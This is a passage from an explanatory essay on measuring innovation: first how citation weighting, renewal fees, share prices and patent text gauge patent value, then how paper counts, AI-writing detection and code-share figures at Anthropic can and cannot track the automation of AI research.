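The simple count peaked in 1977, when most of the valuable innovation was over. Between 1973 and 1982, the simple count of scanner manufacturers' patents had a correlation of only 0.13 with the value of innovations three months later, while the weighted count had a correlation of 0.76. R&D spending, however, correlated more strongly with the simple count of all CT patents five months later (0.93) than with the weighted count (0.58). Simple counts thus measured firms' effort, much as Schmookler had come to think, and weighted counts were a better guide to what the firms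 achieved.

Citation-weighted counts were still an imperfect guide to value. The weighted count was higher in 1977 than in any other year, although that year's innovations were worth only a sixth as much as those of 1976. Trajtenberg got a closer fit by raising each patent's citations to a power before adding them up. When value was measured as the gain to a typical buyer, a power of 1.3 fitted best and increased the correlation from 0.69 to 0.81. A patent with ten citations then counts as about 21 patents instead of 11, so value seems to rise more than proportionally with citations. But he chose the best-fitting of several powers using ten yearly observations, so the fit would probably be weaker in new data.

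Early patents might also receive more citations just because more patents come after them. To test this, Trajtenberg calculated how many citations each patent would receive if the references in every later patent were drawn at random from all the earlier CT patents. The first patent would have received about 6 citations, but it actually received 72. The actual pattern was far from random even when he left that patent out, so age alone can't explain the pattern.

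The study's main limitation is that it covers only one product, which was unusual in that almost all of its value came in its first few years. Trajtenberg acknowledged this and added that hardly anyone had suitable value estimates for other products. Economists use patents largely because such estimates are rare.

### Citations and the value of companies

Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market value and patent citations*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, by asking whether investors put a higher price on companies whose patents receive more citations. They matched more than half a million patents to US manufacturing companies with publicly traded shares. Their outcome was Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its physical assets. A high q means that investors think the company owns something valuable besides buildings and machines, such as knowledge.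 Their equation, without the error term, was:

log q = constant for the year + log(1 + γ₁ × R&D / assets + γ₂ × patents / R&D + γ₃ × citations / patents)

Each ratio adds information to the one before it. A company's R&D spending shows how much it invested in knowledge, its patents per R&D dollar show whether the research produced more than usual, and its citations per patent show whether the results were important.

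R&D, number of patents and citations per patent all helped predict a company's market value. Among companies with the same R&D and number of patents, one more citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3% higher. This is a large effect, although an extra citation is hard to get when the average patent receives just over three. Almost all of the benefit went to companies with the most citations per patent. Companies just below the median of six were worth no more than those far below it. Those with 11 to 20 were worth 35% more than the least cited group, and those with more than 20 were worth 54% more.

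The result is more convincing because a company's value in a given year was related to the citations its patents would receive later, especially those that nobody could have predicted from its past citations. Investors evidently knew something about the quality of these inventions before the citations arrived, so citations and share prices were, at least in part, separate signs of that quality.

The value of an extra citation per patent varied by industry. It was over 50% above average in drugs and medical instruments, and much lower than average in computers and communications. Hall and colleagues attribute this to companies using computing patents as bargaining chips, for which quantity matters more than quality. Citation weights that work well for drug companies may therefore work poorly for chip makers.

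Citations also didn't predict market value better than R&D spending did. This isn't a serious objection to using citations, because companies that make a valuable discovery usually increase their R&D, so spending partly reflects success too.

### Faults that weighting adds

A simple patent count is complete once the patent office has processed the applications, but patents can still receive citations after 50 years. Any citation count therefore leaves out future citations, a problem economists call truncation. This makes recent inventions look less important than old ones, and Hall and colleagues concluded that citations would never be usable for judging current or very recent innovations.

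The average patent also lists more references than it used to, so each citation is weaker evidence of value. A patent in a field with long reference lists will collect more citations than an equally valuable one in another field.

The usual remedy for truncation is to work out what share of its lifetime citations a typical patent has received by a given age and divide by that share. A similar division removes inflation. Here are two invented patents:

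| | Older patent | Newer patent |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 years | 3 years |
| Citations so far | 12 | 5 |
| Usual share of lifetime citations by this age | 60% | 20% |
| Estimated lifetime citations | 20 | 25 |
| Length of the citing patents' reference lists | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Estimate after removing inflation | 20 | 16.7 |

The older patent is ahead on the raw count, the newer one is ahead after the correction for truncation, and the older one is ahead again after the correction for inflation. The newer patent's estimate is also more sensitive to a single citation. Before the correction for inflation, one more citation would raise its estimated lifetime total by five and the older patent's by less than two. A recent patent with no citations gets an estimate of zero however large the correction, although some such patents will turn out to be important.

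Another common correction divides each patent's citations by the average for patents of the same year and field. This adjusts for age, inflation and field at once. If a field has three patents in one year, with 0, 2 and 10 citations, the average is 4 and their weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5. These weights add up to three, the number of patents. The same happens every year, so the field's weighted total is always identical to the simple count and can't show whether invention is increasing. The correction is still useful for comparing companies within a year.

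Corrections can also fail when the mix of inventors changes. Lerner and Seru (2022), in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data*, warn that truncation interacts with such changes, and that the resulting errors can remain after the popular adjustments when researchers total patents by company. Suppose the newer patent in the table belongs to a field where patents receive 40% of their lifetime citations within three years. The right estimate would be 12.5 lifetime citations, half of what the standard correction gives. If young companies dominate that field, researchers would wrongly conclude that young companies make better inventions. Lerner and Seru find that the errors are correlated with companies' characteristics, which makes them much more harmful than random noise. They provide a checklist for avoiding these errors and suggest that machine learning could help.

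Many patent citations are added by examiners rather than inventors. *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* (2006) used a change in US records to separate examiners' citations from the rest. Examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. This is a serious problem for treating citations as evidence that one inventor learned from another. In a survey of inventors that Hall and colleagues describe, about half of all citations didn't seem to reflect any flow of knowledge. Examiners' citations are less of a problem for estimates of value, because an examiner who cites an old patent against a new application shows that people are still working in the area the old patent opened up, whether or not those people have read it.

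### Renewal fees, share prices and text

Economists have several ways to estimate the value of patents without citations. One is to look at whether owners pay renewal fees, which rise as a patent ages and which the US has charged since 1982. An owner who pays $2,000 for another year presumably expects at least that much benefit, and one who lets the patent lapse expects less. Griliches, Pakes and Hall (1986), in *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity*, argued that renewal records would allow quality-adjusted measures of inventive output. The European evidence that patents had become fewer but more valuable comes from such estimates.

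Renewal data are good for identifying worthless patents but are a poor measure of how much the valuable ones are worth. Two patents renewed to full term look identical in the data, even if one is worth $50,000 and the other $500 million. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions* (1999) dealt with this by surveying the owners of 964 inventions whose German patents had been renewed to full term. According to Hall and colleagues, the survey asked owners at what price they would have sold the patent three years after filing. Their answers rose by an average of about $1 million per citation. Patents renewed to full term also had significantly more citations than those allowed to lapse. Citations therefore correlate with both renewal and owners' estimates of value, and are most useful for comparing the most valuable patents, which renewal data can't distinguish.

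Renewals and citations take years to accumulate, but share prices provide an estimate of a patent's value within days. If a company worth $10 billion gains 0.1% relative to the market when it receives a patent, investors have added $10 million to its value. The patent is worth more than that, because investors had already allowed for the chance of a grant. If they had put that chance at 65%, the rise reflects only the remaining 35%, and the patent is worth about $29 million.

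But share prices often move by far more than 0.1% in a day for reasons unrelated to patents, so economists have to assume how much of the movement is noise and how patent values are distributed. The estimate for any single patent depends heavily on those assumptions. When a large company receives dozens of patents on the same day, economists also have to divide one price change among all of them. The method excludes companies without publicly traded shares.

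Another limitation of renewal fees and share prices is that they reflect a patent's value to its owner, which can differ greatly from its value to everyone else. CT scanner manufacturers competed so intensely that, as a group, they made no net profit over the period Trajtenberg studied. The billions of dollars of benefit he estimated went to the buyers, so a measure based on the manufacturers' share prices could have missed most of it.

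A more recent method compares the wording of patents. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) treats a patent as significant if its text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. Like citation counts, this method assumes that others build on important inventions, but it doesn't depend on what applicants and examiners choose to list. It still depends on later patents, so recent inventions remain hard to judge. It could also mistake a change in vocabulary for a breakthrough if a patent was among the first to use a term that then became fashionable.

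Kelly and colleagues found that their text-similarity measure predicts future citations and correlates strongly with market value. The correlation with market value is better evidence that the measure tracks how valuable a patent is. Citations and text similarity could both be high because many companies crowded into an area, whether or not it was valuable, but investors have a financial reason to care whether it was.

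### When the evidence for a weight goes out of date

Trajtenberg's test covers scanners from the 1970s and early 1980s, and the main results of Hall and colleagues come from 1979 to 1988, so neither shows that a citation means the same thing today. When Hall and colleagues compared 1976–84 with 1985–92 in their own data, they found that R&D, patents and citations had all become much worse at explaining market value. They thought the changes in patenting behind the surge of the 1980s were probably the cause.

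Citation habits later changed much more. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020), in *Patent citations reexamined*, found that in recent years fewer than 5% of patents had more than 100 references each, but these patents accounted for 46.8% of all references. Examiners told them that it is extremely difficult to review so many references in the time available. A patent's citation count now depends heavily on whether it appears in some of these long lists. Kuhn and colleagues also found that the text of citing and cited patents had become considerably less similar on average. After repeating several well-known studies, they concluded that general assumptions about what citations mean had misled the field.

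Very high citation counts may no longer indicate higher value. Kuhn and colleagues cite work by Abrams, Akcigit and Popadak, who found that market value rises with citations up to a point and then falls, possibly because companies with the most cited patents are using the patent system strategically. In earlier data from Hall and colleagues, the most cited group was the most valuable.

Trajtenberg may still be right about CT scanners, but a test of a weight is valid only while people produce the underlying data in roughly the same way. When their habits change, anyone still using the weight has to repeat the test, ideally against a measure the change could not have affected. For example, testing text similarity against citations from the 2010s would provide only weak evidence, because citations had become less reliable by then.

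This problem is harder with weights for AI research. A laboratory could wait to see which AI-written code or experiments its researchers later build on, but by then it would probably be using different models with different habits. It could get a faster answer by asking experienced researchers to judge the value of a random sample of recent work without telling them whether a person or an AI system had done it. The laboratory would need to check those judgements too, for instance against how much the sampled work improved later models, and repeat the check for each new generation of models.

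## Research papers and their citations

A research paper is the closest thing AI research has to a patent. It has a date, named authors and a subject category, and papers are easy to count. If AI systems do more of the research, some of the extra work should appear as extra papers. But papers are a less selective record than patents, because no examiner has to approve them before they become public. AI researchers usually post their work on arXiv, a free online archive where volunteer moderators screen submissions without peer review. They often also submit it to one of a few large conferences.

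### The growth in submissions

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The previous doubling had taken eight years. Submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, as Avasthi (2026) points out. Conferences have grown too. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020. Another large conference, ICML, handled over 24,000 papers in 2026. A third, ICLR, received about 60,000 for its 2027 meeting, more than in all its earlier years combined, according to a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026).

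These figures are consistent with AI systems doing more research, but also with the same research being spread over more papers or more people entering the field. Comparing arXiv categories doesn't show which explanation is right. Other categories roughly doubled, and their authors have the same writing tools, so the tools alone don't obviously explain the sixfold rise in the AI category. However, AI also attracts newcomers, who can increase the number of papers without any automation. Its experiments also run on computers, where a coding agent can carry them out overnight, so part of the rise could come from real automation.

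arXiv blames at least part of the growth on propensity. As 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, it complained of "thin" papers with very little in them and of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one piece of work into several submissions.

Some apparent surges in papers are counting errors. The blogger Peter Woit noticed that a search for arXiv papers in theoretical high-energy physics returned 1,192 for December 2025 and 780 for December 2024, and wondered whether AI explained the increase. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, confirmed the numbers but noticed that the search used the date of each paper's latest version. Such a search moves every revised paper out of the month in which it first appeared, so it undercounts past months. Fowlie simulated a field that produces a steady 250 papers a month, with a revision about six months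 later, and still got a surge in the latest month.

### How writing tools raise the count

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much more researchers publish after they start writing with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv and two similar archives, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN mainly for social science. To detect AI use, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that resembled the rewrites, and compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

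Much of this increase probably came from tools that made papers easier to write. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43%, while authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 24%. If the tools mainly helped with experiments, there would be no obvious reason for non-native English speakers to gain more. Owen's interviewees also did not include writing up results in their four stages of research, so a tool could automate all of the writing without automating any of those stages.

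Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their estimates. An author can only become an adopter by posting a paper, so people entering a productive period are more likely to be classed as adopters, whether or not the tools help them. The study also left out the core AI subfields, to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results, and its data end before coding agents became common. It shows that writing tools can raise propensity substantially, but it can't be used to calculate a correction for AI papers in 2026.

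Heavy use of AI needn't lead to many more papers either. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) found AI writing in 25–50% of economics working papers by summer 2026. But he had argued in June that the number of economics papers had not exploded, and the later growth was uneven across outlets.

### Detecting AI in the text

An observer might try to skip the count and measure the share of papers that AI helped to write. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, did this for about 1.2 million biomedical papers, using 379 words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT appeared. One of them is "these". The trend up to 2022 implied that 33% of abstracts would contain it in December 2025, but 50% did. The difference of 17 percentage points understates AI use, because some of the abstracts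 that AI edited would have contained the word anyway. If β is the share of texts with AI help, q the observed frequency of a word, and p its frequency in human and AI-assisted texts, then:

q = (1 − β) × p(human) + β × p(AI)

Nobody can observe p(AI), but it can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible β:

β ≥ (q − p(human)) / (1 − p(human)) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

So AI helped with at least a quarter of the abstracts. Looking for any word from a well-chosen set brings this lower bound closer to the true share, because nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one of those words. With this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025.

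The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have stayed on its earlier trend, although some writers pick up words from AI and others avoid them. The result also depends on which words are tracked. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers and found that "delve", the best-known AI word, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Anyone tracking that word alone would have concluded that scientists were giving up AI. Estimates made by comparing papers with AI-written samples depend on the model and prompts used to produce the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated AI use at 35% and 18%.

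The share of papers written with AI help would be a poor indicator of AI R&D automation even if a detector could measure it perfectly. It counts a paper whose grammar a chatbot corrected the same as one whose experiments an agent designed and ran. If AI writing is as common in AI research as in biomedicine, the share can also grow by only another 11 percentage points, however much more of the research AI takes over.

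Bekkerman and colleagues looked for deeper changes and found mostly that old trends had continued. For example, computer science papers have become more alike in topic, but that began well before 2022. Growth in the number of computer science and physics papers, however, sped up after 2022, which the researchers associate with language models. Their data end in 2025 and so miss most of the latest surge. Still, the study is a reason not to attribute every change since ChatGPT to AI.

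### Polished prose and quality

One could try to repair the count by leaving out weak papers. Good writing used to help tell which papers were weak, since people who took care over their research often took care over the text. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of papers' prose by the length of its sentences and words. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Many of these papers were too recent to have finished peer review, but the same reversal appeared in the reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

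The finding is that elaborate prose is a bad sign among AI-assisted papers, not that these papers are worse on the whole. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality. Excluding every paper that sounds like AI would therefore discard good work along with bad, and excluding badly written papers would no longer remove much.

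A count of papers includes even those with no findings. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 30 ICLR submissions and arXiv papers that contain blanks or admittedly made-up results. One describes its values as "simulated placeholder results" that should be replaced with real ones. Shah stresses that this doesn't establish whether AI was involved.

### AI authors and AI reviewers

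An AI system has already got a paper through peer review, which might seem a better filter. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent. Its system had developed the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed. This was a real result, but workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger batch.

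Reviewers now use AI as well. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis of ICLR 2026 that classed 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated and 9% of submitted papers as more than half AI text. An AI-written paper that passes review may therefore have been judged partly by another AI system.

It isn't clear how much this changes decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Which policy reviewers were assigned had almost no effect on which papers were accepted. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted to using a model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended. The experiment also compared two policies for human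 reviewers, so it provides little evidence about reviews that AI writes alone.

Counts of accepted papers are no more reliable. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, about 25% of submissions. If a conference accepts roughly the same share every year, its accepted papers will grow as fast as its submissions, and if it has room for a fixed number, they won't grow at all. The total doesn't track the amount of good research in either case. Reviewers also miss errors. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, mentions an analysis that found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS papers, or 1% of the total, with a reference to work that doesn't exist.

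### Limits on submissions

Archives and conferences have responded with rules that also affect the number of papers. In late 2025, arXiv tightened enforcement against review articles and opinion pieces in computer science, which it considered especially quick to write with AI, 404 Media reported. By July 2026 it was threatening to suspend authors for a year if they submitted unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Since October it has allowed each person only two submissions a month, including any that it rejects.

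NeurIPS used Pangram, a program that estimates whether passages of text are AI-generated, to check submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of 969 submissions. NeurIPS cautions that this indicates substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper, not that AI wrote every word.

Submissions to arXiv kept growing at first despite its author cap. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports another record in October, with 42,152 submissions. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

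If the total flattens, it will be hard to tell whether researchers are producing less or the cap is working. Griliches could use patent applications instead of grants, but the arXiv cap restricts submissions themselves, so there is no earlier stage to look at. Avasthi objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to how much time volunteer moderators have. She thinks AI has made research itself faster, and that someone working with agents can now get from one question to the next in days. If she is right, the cap will hide some of the automation that observers are trying to measure.

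### Citations to and from AI

Weighting papers by citations would discount many of the empty ones, since few people would cite them. But citations to papers, like citations to patents, arrive too late to judge recent work. By the time they arrive, the leading companies will have replaced the models used to help write this year's papers.

AI also changes which papers get cited. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, researchers cited work that was on average about 0.4 years newer and slightly less cited. That may be good for science, as it suggests people are finding overlooked papers. But a paper's citations then depend partly on what a search tool or chatbot tends to recommend, which can change with every new model.

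Some authors evidently don't check the references they get. ChatAI describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with fabricated citations rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. References to real papers that nobody has read are a greater danger to a citation index, because they raise those papers' scores, while fabricated citations don't add to the score of any real paper.

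Citation counts have also become easy to inflate deliberately. Ten people who each use their full arXiv allowance can post 240 papers a year. If agents write all of these papers and each one cites the group's main paper, that paper gains 240 citations. The first CT patent received less than a third as many from later CT patents in more than a decade. An index could exclude citations between members of the same group, but it couldn't exclude those that cooperating groups exchange.

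### Research that companies don't publish

Secrecy reduces the number of papers published, even as writing tools increase it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months to publish generative AI papers that it considered strategically important. Both companies had built their reputations on open publication. They seem to have become less inclined to publish, for commercial reasons, before AI was doing much of their research.

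This matters out of proportion to the number of missing papers, because the missing research is probably the most automated. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Most people who post on arXiv work elsewhere and have to wait for the release, so a count of public papers mainly covers researchers with older tools. Toner and colleagues also think AI R&D could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are in use. The number of public papers might not change at all during that acceleration.

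The cases of OpenAI and Google DeepMind show the direction in which publication has changed, but not the share of publishable results that each company publishes. An outsider can count a company's papers, but calculating that share also requires the number of results the company could have published. A fall in papers per researcher doesn't establish that the share has fallen, since staff may have moved from research to products. Mansfield obtained the equivalent figure for patents by asking firms what share of their inventions they patented. AI companies could likewise report how many research projects they finished each year and how many they published, without revealing the projects' findings.

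### Two imagined years

Suppose that a field normally produces 1,000 equally important findings a year, and that AI progresses in proportion to them. The number of papers is then:

papers = findings × share published × papers per published finding

In one hypothetical year, better writing tools lead researchers to split every published finding into two papers. In another, automation raises the number of findings by half, but the companies responsible become more secretive.

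| | Normal year | Better writing tools | Automation and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share published | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Papers per published finding | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Papers | 600 | 1,200 | 450 |

The count doubles in the year when progress does not speed up and falls by 25% in the year when progress speeds up by 50%, so an observer who relied on it would misjudge both years.

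If all these changes happened in the same year, there would be 1,500 × 0.3 × 2 = 900 papers, 50% more than normal. Findings would also have grown by 50%, so the observer would get the right answer by luck, and might go on trusting the count the following year, when the two errors no longer cancelled out.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining publication data with benchmark results to see whether rapid growth in research leads to better performance. This would help in both imagined years. But most of the help would come from the benchmarks, with the papers mainly adding information about which topics researchers are pursuing.

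### What papers can still show

What authors disclose about AI in their papers is a more useful indicator than the number of papers. The share of papers that disclose a given use of AI doesn't change if every author's propensity to publish changes by the same proportion. For example, suppose 5 of 100 papers report that an AI system chose the research idea. If all authors then split their work into twice as many papers, 10 of 200 will report it, which is still 5%.

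Some researchers may write more papers per finding than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers, found more AI-modified text in papers whose first authors often post preprints. If heavy users of AI also write more papers per finding, their share of papers will exaggerate their part in the research. Sampling authors instead of papers, and asking each about one recent project, would avoid much of this bias.

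Current disclosure rules mostly don't collect the information needed to track automation. The *Journal of Econometrics* requires authors to name any AI tool used to prepare the manuscript and explain why they used it. Under that rule, an economist has to declare using a chatbot to improve the English, but might not have to declare that an agent ran the entire analysis. Disclosure forms would need separate questions on whether a person or an AI chose the idea, built the experiment, ran it and analysed the results. Some authors would still hide their use of AI, so it would be worth comparing the answers with those from an anonymous survey like the one at ICML.

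A single well-documented paper can also show that an AI system has carried out some part of AI research at least once. Measuring how often this happens inside the leading companies requires records that they create whether or not they publish, starting with their code.

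## Lines of code and commits

Software companies keep a full history of their code so that programmers can trace and undo mistakes. A programmer saves a change as a commit, bundles one or more commits into a pull request, and merges it into the shared codebase once it passes review. The history shows who made each change, when, and how many lines it added or removed. Companies keep these records even when they publish no research, so growing reluctance to publish doesn't distort them as it does paper counts.

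In June 2026, Anthropic released two figures about its own code. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day as in earlier years.

### What Anthropic counted

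The 80% is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers this conservative, because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code that other software generated automatically. The figure excludes scripts and experimental code that nobody merges, which is a large omission for an indicator of research, since a researcher may write a program to test one idea and never use it again. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when such code is included.

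The eightfold increase is an average per "active contributor". According to Kwa, Anthropic's chart defines this as anyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months, so someone who merged one small fix last autumn still counts this summer. If Claude has enabled salespeople to merge an occasional change, they lower the average, and the increase among full-time engineers is larger than eightfold. Kwa thinks it unlikely that occasional contributors have stopped coding, which would make the eightfold figure an overestimate instead.

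Changes in who works at Anthropic explain very little of the increase. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*, junior employees fell from 21% of Anthropic's technical staff in early 2025 to 14% in 2026. Even if juniors merged no code, this shift would raise the average by only about 9% (0.86 / 0.79). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

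Anthropic is inconsistent about the baseline. It says in its introduction that engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but later compares their output with 2024. Kwa uses 2021–2024, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the first quarter of 2023. Most of these differences matter little because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Including 2025 matters because output rose that year, reaching 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level by the fourth quarter. If it averaged 1.75 times that level over the year, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.15 times the 2021–2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.2 times the 2021–2024 level. Kwa's quarterly figures put the second quarter of 2026 at 8.0 times the 2021–2024 level, so the flat years are probably the right baseline.

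Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. It also says that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. This removes one reason to pad the count, but code can also get longer unintentionally.

### Share and output per person

The share of code that AI writes and the amount of code per person are linked by a simple formula:

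lines per person = lines people write themselves / (1 − AI share)

When AI writes 80% of the lines of code, total output may have risen fivefold or not at all. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines a day. If they still write 100 themselves, the total is now 100 / 0.2 = 500 lines. If they write only 20 and leave the rest to AI, the total is still 20 / 0.2 = 100 lines.

By this formula, Anthropic's engineers would be writing more code by hand than they used to. If code per person is 8 times the old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything that engineers wrote before. But one employee told Anthropic that they had last written code about five months earlier. Claude or other software probably produced much of the other 20%, in which case the 80% figure is too low.

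The share of code written with AI can also be high when output has risen much less than the share suggests. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that engineers wrote 70–90% of their code with Claude Code's help, while the number of pull requests they merged per day had risen by 67%. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it rises more slowly as it gets closer to that limit. If people's own output stays constant, moving from 80% to 90% requires total code to double, and so does moving from 90% to 95%. Someone tracking only the share would think automation was slowing down.

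### The dispute over 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" at Anthropic. When the interviewer asked about it, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. News articles repeated the "absolutely true" claim.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction had not come true. AI wrote 90% of merged lines in a minority of teams, but about 50% across the whole company. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with employees that others cannot check. But Anthropic also distinguished merged code from other code in its 2026 disclosure, published after Redwood had asked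 for a precise figure with a stated definition.

Redwood expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 is more than 80%, with known gaps in attribution, which suggests that Redwood's timing was about right. The share is higher on some teams. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts it at roughly 90% for the team that develops Claude Code, and the head of Anthropic's platform engineering team said in October that Claude writes all of that team's code.

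Comparing companies is even harder. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that the company's models were authoring or co-authoring about 80% of its code. "Co-authoring" could include a change in which the model wrote three lines out of a hundred, so the match with Anthropic's 80% may be a coincidence.

Redwood also guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that programmers review code before merging it, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had collapsed. But a well-written tool that hardly anyone needs would pass review and still raise AI's share of merged code. Redwood nevertheless thought the share of merged lines written by AI was worth tracking, since it is easier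 to measure than AI's effect on speed.

### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.8

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift from the eightfold increase. The model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other work at all. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M, uplift is then:

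U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The result is sensitive to β. Uplift would be 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β but keeps it fixed for simplicity.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. The true elasticity, σ, could be lower, in which case extra code is of little use without more ideas to go with it. It could also be higher, in which case researchers can make up for a shortage of ideas by running more code. The general version has two equations:

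U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The new quantity, g, is how many times faster a researcher codes with AI than without it. It differs from M because researchers change how much time they spend coding. Kwa assumes they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

With σ = 2 we can solve the equations by hand. The first becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5, and the second becomes 8 = g² / U. Combining them gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.83 and U is 2.91. Researchers who code 4.83 times as fast must also spend 8 / 4.83 = 1.66 times as long on it to merge eight times as much, so coding goes from 50% of their time to 83%. Kwa's table covers other values of σ:

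| Elasticity (σ) | Uplift (U) | Coding speed-up needed (g) | Time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2.0 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3.0 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

Uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so they can only have merged eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast. That speed-up frees a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

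At zero elasticity, an eightfold increase would be impossible, because researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would free only half their time, so they could at most double both. Kwa considers it implausible that the speed-up is more than 23 times or that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time coding, and therefore rules out any elasticity (σ) below 0.5.

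The offset is this close only because M happens to be about 8. Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in uplift is:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4, and is only 0.08 at M = 8. If code per person reached 20 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. The conversion from code to uplift will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

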